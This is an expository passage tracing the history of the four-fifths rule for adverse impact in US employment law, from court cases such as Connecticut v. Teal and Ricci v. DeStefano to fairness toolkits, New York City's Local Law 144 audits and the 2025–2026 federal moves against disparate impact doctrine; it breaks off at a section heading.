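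Significance also depends on how much data the parties combine. The expert in *Stagi* merged 716 separate pools of potential applicants into one, and the plaintiffs in *Jones* added up eight years of tests. Merging data makes a given gap more significant. But the formula assumes that results are independent, and many of Boston's officers took the test year after year. In an example from Meier and colleagues, 40 of 100 people in one group and 60 of 100 in another pass a test, a gap of 2.83 standard deviations. If the people come in clusters of four who always pass or fail together, each group has only 25 independent results, and the gap is 1.41 standard deviations.

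### The case for using both

Meier and colleagues favored requiring a plaintiff to show both a ratio below 80 percent and a statistically significant difference. They read the guidelines as requiring both, although the text generally treats a low ratio alone as evidence of adverse impact. California had adopted a similar rule in 1972. According to Meier and colleagues, compliance officers who applied California's rule had trouble performing significance tests correctly and came to rely on the tests much less. The federal agencies then reaffirmed the role of significance, but in wording that was easier to apply, and nobody ever proposed the ratio alone as proof in court.

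Their main objection to using significance alone is that no two groups of applicants are random samples from the same population. Groups differ in schooling, experience and reasons for applying, so a small gap in passing rates is almost inevitable, and with enough applicants any gap becomes significant. They calculate that if a test's true passing rates are 65 and 70 percent, an employer with 320 applicants from each group has about a 23 percent chance of a significant result. With 3,200 from each group, the chance is about 99 percent. The larger employer would almost certainly have to defend the same test that the smaller one could probably use without challenge.

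Some courts had already considered whether a statistically significant difference was also substantial. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), 89.5 percent of Black clerks and 96.6 percent of white clerks passed a promotion test, a gap of 3.94 standard deviations. The trial judge did not consider the difference substantial, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) criticized the *Jones* decision and argued that courts should require practical significance.

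A combined test would also distinguish between the First Circuit's two hypothetical police departments, if courts counted firings. The department that fires 90 Black officers and no white ones has a ratio of zero and a gap of about 15 standard deviations, so it would fail both parts. The department that fires one Black officer also has a ratio of zero, but its gap is only about 1.5 standard deviations, so it would not have to justify itself. The hair test, like the first department, would fail both parts.

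A combined test would hurt people who apply to large employers with moderate gaps in hiring rates. The company in the earlier example hires 60 percent of 8,000 white applicants and 50 percent of 4,000 Black applicants. The gap is about ten standard deviations and represents 400 jobs, but the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.83 and the ratio of the rejection rates is 0.80, so neither is below four-fifths. Under a combined test, the company would never have to show that its hiring procedure works. That may be acceptable for an agency deciding which employers to investigate first, since it can return to the others later, but it is harder to accept in court, where the rejected applicants would lose their case before anyone had looked at the procedure.

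## 1978–2009: How employers adjusted their hiring to the threshold

Most employers never argued about standard deviations in court. They could avoid validating a test by changing their hiring results, and the guidelines' "bottom line" provision often made this easiest at the end of the process.

### The bottom line as an incentive

Under this provision, section 4C, the EEOC and its partner agencies would usually not challenge individual parts of a selection process if the process as a whole showed no adverse impact. They made exceptions for a part that prolonged job assignments caused by past discrimination, and for a requirement, such as a minimum height, that courts had already found unrelated to similar jobs.

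Blumrosen illustrates the provision with 50 white and 50 Black applicants. Thirty white and 10 Black applicants pass a test, 20 and 7 of them then pass an interview, and the employer hires 6 from each group. The test has an impact ratio of 0.33, but the whole process has a ratio of 1.00. The interview barely narrows the gap, since about two-thirds of each group pass it. The employer closes the gap in the last step by hiring 6 of the 7 remaining Black candidates and 6 of the 20 remaining white candidates. The agencies would not normally ask this employer to validate its test.

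Blumrosen thought this was how the law ought to work. He described *Griggs* as the stick and the bottom line as the "carrot" for employers that hired more minorities and women. He expected it to appeal most to employers who relied on subjective judgement. Courts tended to demand objective standards when subjective decisions had an adverse impact, so meeting the bottom line was virtually the only way to keep some discretion. He also expected the counting to be temporary, because once a company employed enough Black workers, word-of-mouth recruiting would bring in more.

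An employer that followed this advice in 1980 also had some protection against lawsuits by white applicants. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court had allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers. The EEOC had issued guidelines on affirmative action that shielded employers who relied on them in good faith, even if a court later rejected the agency's reading of the law.

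### Connecticut v. Teal

Blumrosen read several Supreme Court decisions as already accepting the bottom line. According to *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990), most federal courts that had considered it as a defence also accepted it. The Supreme Court rejected the defence two years after Blumrosen wrote.

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. The first step to keeping their posts was a written test, which all four failed. Black candidates scored an average of 6.7 points lower than white candidates, and the state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect of that gap. The pass counts come from counsel's oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, and the promotion figures come from the Court's opinion.

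| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all who took the test | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The state made these promotions more than a year after the four employees sued and about a month before trial. The appeals court described the last step as an affirmative action program, but the state disputed that description. The state argued that the overall result, which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence.

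The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Justice William Brennan pointed out that Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The test had denied Teal the chance to compete, and promoting eleven other Black candidates did not restore it. The guidelines did not help the state either, because the agencies had said that a person rejected at one stage could still sue.

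Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the employees had proved their case with figures about a group, then denied the state the right to answer with figures about the same group. McConnell, in *Affirmative Action after Teal*, remarked on how heavily the Court's liberal justices had relied on individual rights. Powell was right that disparate impact is a claim about groups, but his approach would let an employer keep a useless test indefinitely as long as it made up for the test's effect by favoring other members of the group.

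The state's result also does not look balanced under the agencies' four-fifths rule. White candidates were promoted at 59 percent of the rate for Black candidates, although the gap was not statistically significant.

After *Teal*, meeting the four-fifths rule overall still protected an employer from most federal enforcement, but applicants could sue over a single stage of the hiring process. A careful employer therefore had to check the ratio at each stage.

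### Ways to move the ratio

Lowering the pass mark was the simplest method, but for some tests the employer had to lower it a long way. If white and Black scores follow bell curves of the same width, 0.79 standard deviations apart as in Sackett and colleagues' figures for cognitive tests, the pass mark affects the ratio like this:

| White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
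|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.65 |
| 93% | 75% | 0.81 |

An employer with such a test would have to pass more than nine in ten white applicants to reach a ratio of 0.80, and the test would then screen out few people. Lowering the passing score that far would be harmful if people below the old score could not do the job safely, but not if the old score was as poorly founded as Albemarle's.

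An employer could also pass nearly everyone and then hire from the top of the list. *Hammon v. Barry Brief Amici Curiae* (1985), by the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and two other civil-rights groups, describes this practice at the District of Columbia's fire department. On the 1980 entrance test, 713 of 724 Black applicants and 205 of 207 white applicants passed, so the ratio of their pass rates was 0.99. But the city hired in order of score, and only two of its first 23 recruits were Black. By 1984 it had hired 21 percent of the Black test-takers and 35 percent of the white ones, a ratio of 0.60. Black recruits also waited longer to be hired, which delayed their eligibility for promotion. The brief argues for an affirmative action plan, but its counts come from agreed facts and a hearing examiner's findings. The EEOC and its partners had already warned, in section 5G of their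 guidelines, that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking.

Banding made ranking less strict by treating nearby scores as ties. Psychologists usually base the width of a band on measurement error, which is how much a person's score would vary from one sitting to another. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.90, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The standard error of one score is 10 × √(1 − 0.90), or 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is 3.2 × √2, or 4.5 points, and multiplying by the usual 1.96 gives a band of about 9 points. A candidate who scored 87 would then tie with one who scored 95, and the employer could choose between them on other grounds.

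How the employer breaks ties within a band affects the ratio. Preferring minority candidates raises it most, and in 1992 the Ninth Circuit let San Francisco's police department consider race when breaking ties. Frank Schmidt, the psychologist behind validity generalization, objected that a difference too small to be statistically significant is still a difference. In the example, the 8-point gap is 0.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.31 between scores and performance, the higher scorer can be expected to perform about a quarter of a standard deviation better. An employer might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for something else.

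Employers could also change the ratio by changing the applicant pool, the denominator in each group's selection rate. The agencies wanted employers to recruit in new places, though this could lower the ratio. Narrowing the definition of an applicant could raise it without any change in hiring. In 2005 the Labor Department's contract compliance office decided that people who applied online would count as applicants only if they met a job's basic qualifications. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job that requires a degree, 60 and 40 of them have one, and the employer hires 30 and 20. The ratio is 0.67 if everyone counts and 1.00 if only graduates do, because the second calculation leaves out the effect of the degree requirement, which caused the whole disparity. The office said it would compare contractors' applicant pools with labor-market data, a much rougher check that could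 still reveal such a requirement.

Other employers dropped their tests and let supervisors decide. Blumrosen thought the technical demands of validation might persuade an employer that it was easier to "switch than fight". Until 1988, an employer might also hope to escape *Griggs* altogether by adding an interview to a test. The Supreme Court applied *Griggs* to subjective decisions in *Watson* that year, partly to prevent this. Even after *Watson*, a rejected applicant has less to examine than with a test, and a harder time showing what a supervisor's unrecorded impressions had to do with the job.

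### The General Aptitude Test Battery

Scoring people against members of their own group was the most exact method, and the federal government used it on a large scale with the General Aptitude Test Battery. The U.S. Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, had developed this set of 12 short tests in the 1940s, and state job offices used it to decide which applicants to refer to employers. In the early 1980s the service began extending the battery to nearly all jobs, relying on John Hunter's work on validity generalization, even though the department's contract compliance office rejected it.

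Referring people in order of their raw scores would have excluded many Black and Hispanic applicants, so the service converted each score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. With a gap of 0.79 standard deviations between the average Black and white scores, the average Black score is at the 50th percentile among Black applicants but only the 21st among white applicants. A job office that referred everyone above the 50th percentile of their own group would have an impact ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.43 if it used raw scores with a cut-off at the white average.

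In 1986 the Justice Department objected that this was illegal racial discrimination, and the two departments left the question to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee's 1989 report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, found that scores on the battery correlated only modestly with job performance, at roughly 0.3, well below Hunter's estimate. The committee still recommended that the score adjustments continue.

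The committee justified adjusting the scores as a correction for the test's weakness, because the errors of a weak test fall unevenly. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, a given score predicts the same performance for both groups, and the pass mark is the average white score. Of two applicants who would both perform at the average level for white workers, a white applicant has a 50 percent chance of passing and a Black applicant about 23 percent. The chances differ because, with a weak test, most of the gap in average scores remains even between people who would do equally good work.

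Critics answered that two people with the same raw score have the same predicted performance, and that the adjustment ranked them differently because of their race. Both arguments are statistically correct. When groups differ in average score and the test is imperfect, an employer usually cannot both treat equal scorers alike and give equally good workers the same chance of being hired, so choosing between these goals is a moral and political decision.

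The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers and referral agencies from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so employers still had to answer for a low ratio, but they had lost the most precise way to raise it.

Banding remained legal after the ban. In 2001 the Seventh Circuit upheld Chicago's use of it for firefighters' promotions, comparing it to replacing number grades with letter grades. The court added that a city could not adopt bands to make Black candidates' scores look higher.

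### Ricci v. DeStefano

New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a test after seeing the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court limited when an employer may do that.

In 2003 the city gave exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain in its fire department. It had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop them. The firm interviewed officers, rode with them on duty and surveyed them about their work, deliberately including extra minority firefighters at each step. Two of the three assessors on every oral panel were minorities. Under the city's contract with the firefighters' union, the written exam counted for 60 percent of the score and the oral exam for 40.

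| Exam and group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | 1.00 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |

Every ratio is far below 0.80, but the groups of candidates are small. The gap between Black and white candidates' selection rates was 1.9 standard deviations for lieutenant and 1.3 for captain. If two more Black candidates for captain had passed, their group's ratio would have risen to 0.98.

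The promotions would have been more lopsided than the pass rates. City rules required each vacancy to go to one of the top three scorers, so only ten people were eligible for the eight lieutenant posts, and all ten were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain posts.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city's lawyer advised the civil service board to reject the results. A rival test developer, who had not studied the exams in detail, told the board they were "reasonably good" but suggested that simulated emergencies might work better. The city did not ask its consultants for the technical report that their contract provided for. The board split two to two, so the results did not take effect and nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

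The Court ruled for them, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, which is intentional discrimination unless there is a valid excuse. Fear of a disparate impact suit would count as one only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose. Kennedy took that standard from constitutional cases about government programs to remedy past discrimination.

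Nobody disputed that the pass rates made a prima facie case, but Kennedy considered that far from enough. The city also needed strong evidence either that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less exclusionary alternative, and it had evidence of neither. It had not shown that different weights for the written and oral parts would have selected officers equally well. Banding the scores after seeing them to help minority candidates would have violated the 1991 ban.

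Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have asked only whether the city had good cause to think the exams would fail in court. Her standard would make it easier for an employer to abandon a bad test. Under Kennedy's standard, an employer that suspects its test is bad must build a strong case against itself, which rejected applicants could then use.

The majority's concern about timing is still persuasive. Before an exam, the Court said, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. After the exam, candidates have already relied on it. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on having a neighbor read them onto tape. The employer also knows by then who would gain from a change. An AI developer that redefines a capability threshold after seeing a model's results invites similar suspicion.

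### Gaming and intended compliance

Few of these responses were attempts to game the rule. An employer that met the ratio by hiring more Black workers did what the agencies had invited it to do, and Blumrosen would have counted that as success even if the employer never learned whether its test worked.

Gaming is clearest when the ratio changes but the hires do not. An employer can change the ratio this way by leaving people without a degree out of the count when the job does not need one. Citing a 99 percent pass rate for a test that the employer uses to rank people would also be gaming, and the District of Columbia's hiring figures show the difference between passing such a test and being hired. *Teal* is a less clear case because the promotions were real, but the employer made them just before trial and left the test unchanged.

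### Did the threshold produce quotas?

Critics from Blackmun in *Albemarle* to the Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) have objected that disparate impact law drives employers to quotas. The office contends that the threat of liability pushes, and even coerces, employers into decisions based on race. It cites court opinions, the incentives in the guidelines and the example of New Haven. This evidence shows that the pressure existed and that one city yielded to it, but it doesn't show how often employers in general yielded.

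If employers adjusted their hiring to meet the four-fifths rule, their impact ratios should cluster just above 0.80, as reported incomes sometimes cluster just below a tax threshold. This is hard to check because the annual reports large employers send to the EEOC count employees, not applicants. Researchers have mostly studied changes in the racial makeup of workforces instead.

Blumrosen cites an increase in the number of Black men working as officials and managers. Large employers reported 14,000 in 1966 and 177,000 in 1978, while the number of white men in these jobs rose from 1.9 million to 2.8 million. But nearly all of that growth came before the Uniform Guidelines, so the federal 80 percent rule of 1978 cannot explain it.

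The economist Jonathan Leonard looked more directly for quotas in a 1985 study of federal contractors, which had to set numerical goals for hiring minorities and women. Contractors that set higher goals later employed more people from these groups, but they generally fell well short of their goals. Leonard concluded that the goals had some effect but did not work as strict quotas.

Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) tracked workplaces as they became federal contractors and, in many cases, later stopped being contractors. Five years after a workplace first came under the contractor rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rules no longer applied. An employer that was only filling a quota would have had little reason to continue. Miller attributes part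 of the persistence to better methods of screening applicants. The study is stronger evidence than a national trend because it compares workplaces that came under the rules at different times. But contractors faced hiring goals and compliance reviews as well as the four-fifths rule, so the study cannot isolate the threshold's effect.

Explicit quotas had much larger effects. Justin McCrary (2007) studied police departments that courts had ordered to hire by race and estimated that litigation raised the Black share of new officers by 14 percentage points, with no clear effect on city crime rates. The comparison with 0.8 points is only suggestive, because the 14-point figure covers new hires and the 0.8-point figure covers a whole workforce, which changes more slowly.

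David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) examined whether a useful test must reduce minority hiring. They studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a computerized test over about a year. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet their share of hires did not measurably change, and new employees of all groups stayed longer. Managers had probably already been screening applicants in much the same way as the test. The study covers one company and low-paid jobs, but it gives employers a reason to doubt that replacing a test with a manager's judgement will raise their ratio.

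## 2012–2026: The four-fifths rule in hiring software and local law

Computer scientists who studied discriminatory algorithms needed a definition of discrimination that a program could calculate. Disparate impact doctrine is a three-step argument about evidence, which is hard to program, but the four-fifths rule needs only one division and one comparison. By 2012 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini were studying the ratio as one of a larger class of measures. The best-known version came from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. Under their definition, a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if

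Pr(selected | minority group) / Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

The paper acknowledges that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that employers can justify a disparity, and that its own definition ignores statistical significance. But its formula omits the word "generally" and the exceptions in section 4D. It also shifts the boundary slightly, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes under the agencies' 1979 guidance but fails under the formula.

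### From guideline to code

Feldman and colleagues used the definition to build a test that works without access to the algorithm. Suppose an employer selects 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone selected is white and everyone rejected is Black. This would be wrong for 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, an average error of 45 percent, slightly better than a coin toss. A larger disparity would make guessing easier. So if nobody can guess race from the applicants' data with an average error of 45 percent or less, no algorithm that uses only those data can select 40 percent of Black applicants and have a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 or lower. In general, the cut-off for the average error is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the minority group's selection rate.

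"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" also proposed a way to "repair" data that fail its formula. In its invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair moves both groups to a common scale with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The U.S. Employment Service had done much the same with its within-group percentiles. Congress banned such adjustments to employment test scores in 1991, so an employer that repaired applicants' scores by race would probably break the law even though the repaired scores satisfied the formula.

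*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces how the rule lost its legal context in computer science. The guidelines describe what federal enforcement agencies will generally regard as evidence of disparate impact in employment decisions. The computer-science version treats the rule as the definition of disparate impact and applies it to any favorable outcome and any characteristic with two values, rather than to hiring and to race, sex and ethnicity. It also compares selection rates with the majority group's rate instead of the highest group's. Suppose an employer selects 40 percent of white applicants, who are the majority, 60 percent of Asian applicants and 36 percent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.90 when compared with the majority group but 0.60 when compared with the highest group.

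Watkins and Chen object most strongly to calling this number "disparate impact". A court has to choose a suitable comparison population and statistical test, decide whether the practice caused the gap, and hear the employer's justification. The formula covers only part of the first step. It also encourages the wrong remedy, because a developer can raise the ratio by changing the data without finding out why the groups' results differed.

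They surveyed seven fairness toolkits, software packages that check models for bias, and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. The documentation for one of these, Aequitas, treated any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as fair, for false positive rates as well as selection rates. Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". FairPlay applied the threshold to mortgages, although federal fair-lending regulations do not mention it. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes another toolkit, makes 0.8 the default for every fairness measure but warns users that some cases may need a different standard. The agencies chose the figure to focus hiring investigations, a reason that does not extend to error rates or loans.

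Watkins and Chen put total downloads of the toolkits at more than 600,000 by February 2022. About 392,000 of those were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only toolkit without a suggested threshold, so the total overstates the threshold's reach. Even so, one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80 percent figure from IBM's toolkit. Watkins and Chen acknowledge they cannot show that the 2014 paper caused the toolkits' choices.

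The confusion persists in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact, twelve years after the First Circuit refused to treat it as decisive. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) is more careful and classifies the results of AI résumé screening against two cut-offs, 0.80 and 0.666, the latter derived from statistical significance. A result of 0.70 counts as discriminatory only under the 0.80 cut-off.

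### Checking a decision and building a model to pass

Courts that consider the ratio apply it to decisions an employer has already made, but a software vendor can apply it to a model before it is used on any applicants, and keep changing the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim argue that this makes the ratio much less informative. When a developer adds the four-fifths rule as a constraint, machine learning searches for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.80, rather than the most accurate model overall. Industrial psychologists had long checked the ratio while designing tests, but they weighed it against validity and other considerations. Automated optimization replaces much of that judgment with a trade-off the developer sets in advance.

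The ratio does not measure accuracy at all, so a model that selects people at random will pass, apart from chance variation. A model can also predict well for one group and no better than chance for another:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Selected by the model | 50 | 40 |
| Selected and would do the job well | 40 | 20 |
| Rejected but would have done the job well | 10 | 30 |

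The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the ratio is 0.80 and the model passes under the agencies' guidance. The gap is also about 1.4 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. But only half of the people selected from group B would do the job well, the same share the employer could expect from choosing them at random. A capable applicant from group A has an 80 percent chance of being selected, compared with 40 percent for one from group B.

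Once the employer uses the model, it will see how the 90 people it selected perform, but it will never learn that it rejected 30 capable people from group B. The developer could have found the problem earlier, because the data used to build a model include outcomes as well as predictions. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits before deployment to report how accurate a model is for each group and whether people with the same score perform equally well.

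These checks can also mislead, because if supervisors rated one group unfairly in the past, a model that reproduces their ratings will look accurate. The ratio doesn't use ratings, so this bias cannot distort it. This is one reason Raghavan and Kim would keep tests based on the ratio. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but differ in their effects on each group, and pressure to raise the ratio encourages them to look for the less exclusionary ones.

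A developer can also raise the ratio without changing the model, by adding well-qualified applicants from the group with the lower selection rate to the test data. Even without manipulation, a model that passes on applicants from New York may fail on applicants from Atlanta, or on New York applicants a few years later. For software that searches a database and recommends ten people to a recruiter, it is unclear who counts as an applicant. The denominator could be everyone in the database or only people in the same industry. For these reasons, Raghavan and Kim argue that passing an audit should never protect a company from a later discrimination claim.

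### The EEOC's 2023 document

The EEOC warned employers about some of this in *Select Issues*, a federal technical assistance document published in May 2023. The agency reused its main example from 1979, but with an algorithm scoring a personality test. It called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and said it might not accept a passing ratio as proof that a procedure was lawful. It advised employers to ask software vendors whether they had relied on the ratio or on a standard that courts often use, such as statistical significance. It also warned that an employer could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly told the employer that the tool was fair.

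The EEOC also went further than its 1979 guidance in two ways. First, it said that adverse impact on a combination of groups, such as Asian women, could violate Title VII, whereas in 1979 it had required employers to compare only whole races and sexes. Second, it warned that an employer might be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory algorithm it had considered during development. A company that built several versions of a model could therefore create evidence against itself if it rejected one that worked equally well with less adverse impact.

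The document had no legal force, and the EEOC removed it from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. Title VII did not change, but employers lost the agency's clearest warning against treating a ratio of 0.80 as a guarantee of compliance.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year and publish the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply. Publication was meant to pressure employers and let applicants avoid biased tools.

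If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00 even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them.

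*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law or is exempt, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

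Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. But audit providers told researchers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer has good reason to withhold a low ratio because a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

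*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later examined a larger collection of 44 reports, published up to November 2024 and containing 116 audits, and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53 percent of the audits. Much of the difference between this figure and nine in 386 may come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. An audit that covers every group has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had an independent 3 percent chance of falling below 0.80, about half of such audits would have at least one low ratio.

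Missing data make both figures hard to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose an employer selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50 percent of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The ratio is 0.90. If another 20 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group and were all rejected, that group's rate would be 45 of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Using this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.80 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

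Some audits contained little information about real hiring. The law lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Another 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of hiring records, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually produce a good ratio even if the real tool would not.

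City officials set no passing score, but auditors and vendors already had one, 0.80. Wright and colleagues explain that companies have strong incentives to aim for it because a lower number invites scrutiny. Some reports also included verdicts that the law does not require. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

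Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing system. In December 2025, auditors for the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that it had missed. The state made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*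 (2026) require a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### State rules and Mobley v. Workday

Three states have written broader rules on automated hiring, which also set no pass mark. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias, how good the testing was and how the employer responded to the results can all count as evidence. An employer that tested only the four-fifths ratio could therefore cite that test in court, but its opponents could challenge the test's quality.

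Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it for employment decisions. Colorado's act, as passed in 2024, requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026. In Kaplow's terms, all three states chose standards over a numeric rule, which leaves employers less certain about what they must do to comply.

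The most prominent lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against the software company, not the employers that use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's platform. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

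If courts accept the agency theory, vendors will have to defend the models they have adjusted. A ratio of 0.80 would be a particularly weak defense against the age claim, because the agencies' rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which expressly exclude age discrimination. Feldman and colleagues applied their version of the ratio to age in 2014, using data on German borrowers.

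## 2025–2026: The federal government moves to withdraw the guidelines

For more than forty years nobody managed to revise the Uniform Guidelines, because several agencies shared the text and none could change it alone. Withdrawal was easier because each agency could drop its own copy without the others' consent, and from 2025 they all served under a president who opposed the doctrine behind the guidelines.

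### From an executive order to a legal opinion

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. The Justice Department quotes Trump's complaint that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That exaggerates the employer's burden, because the agencies excuse most small differences under their 80 percent line, and Boston overcame the presumption when it defended its sergeants' exams.

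A president cannot amend a statute by executive order but can influence which cases agencies pursue. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges based on disparate impact alone. It could not yet vote to rescind the guidelines because Trump had removed two Democratic commissioners, leaving too few members to vote. According to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel, the agency lacked a quorum for much of 2025, until a second Republican joined.

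The Justice Department had a simpler task under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Under Title VI, the disparate impact doctrine existed only in agency regulations, not in the statute, so in December 2025 the department repealed the relevant parts of its own regulations. Other agencies need the Attorney General's approval for their Title VI rules, as the department noted in the Federal Register (2025). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists the Transportation, Interior and Commerce departments among those that have repealed similar provisions.

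No agency could do this to Title VII, because Congress had written disparate impact into the statute in 1991. On February 2, 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether those provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The office answered on June 9 that they were not.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

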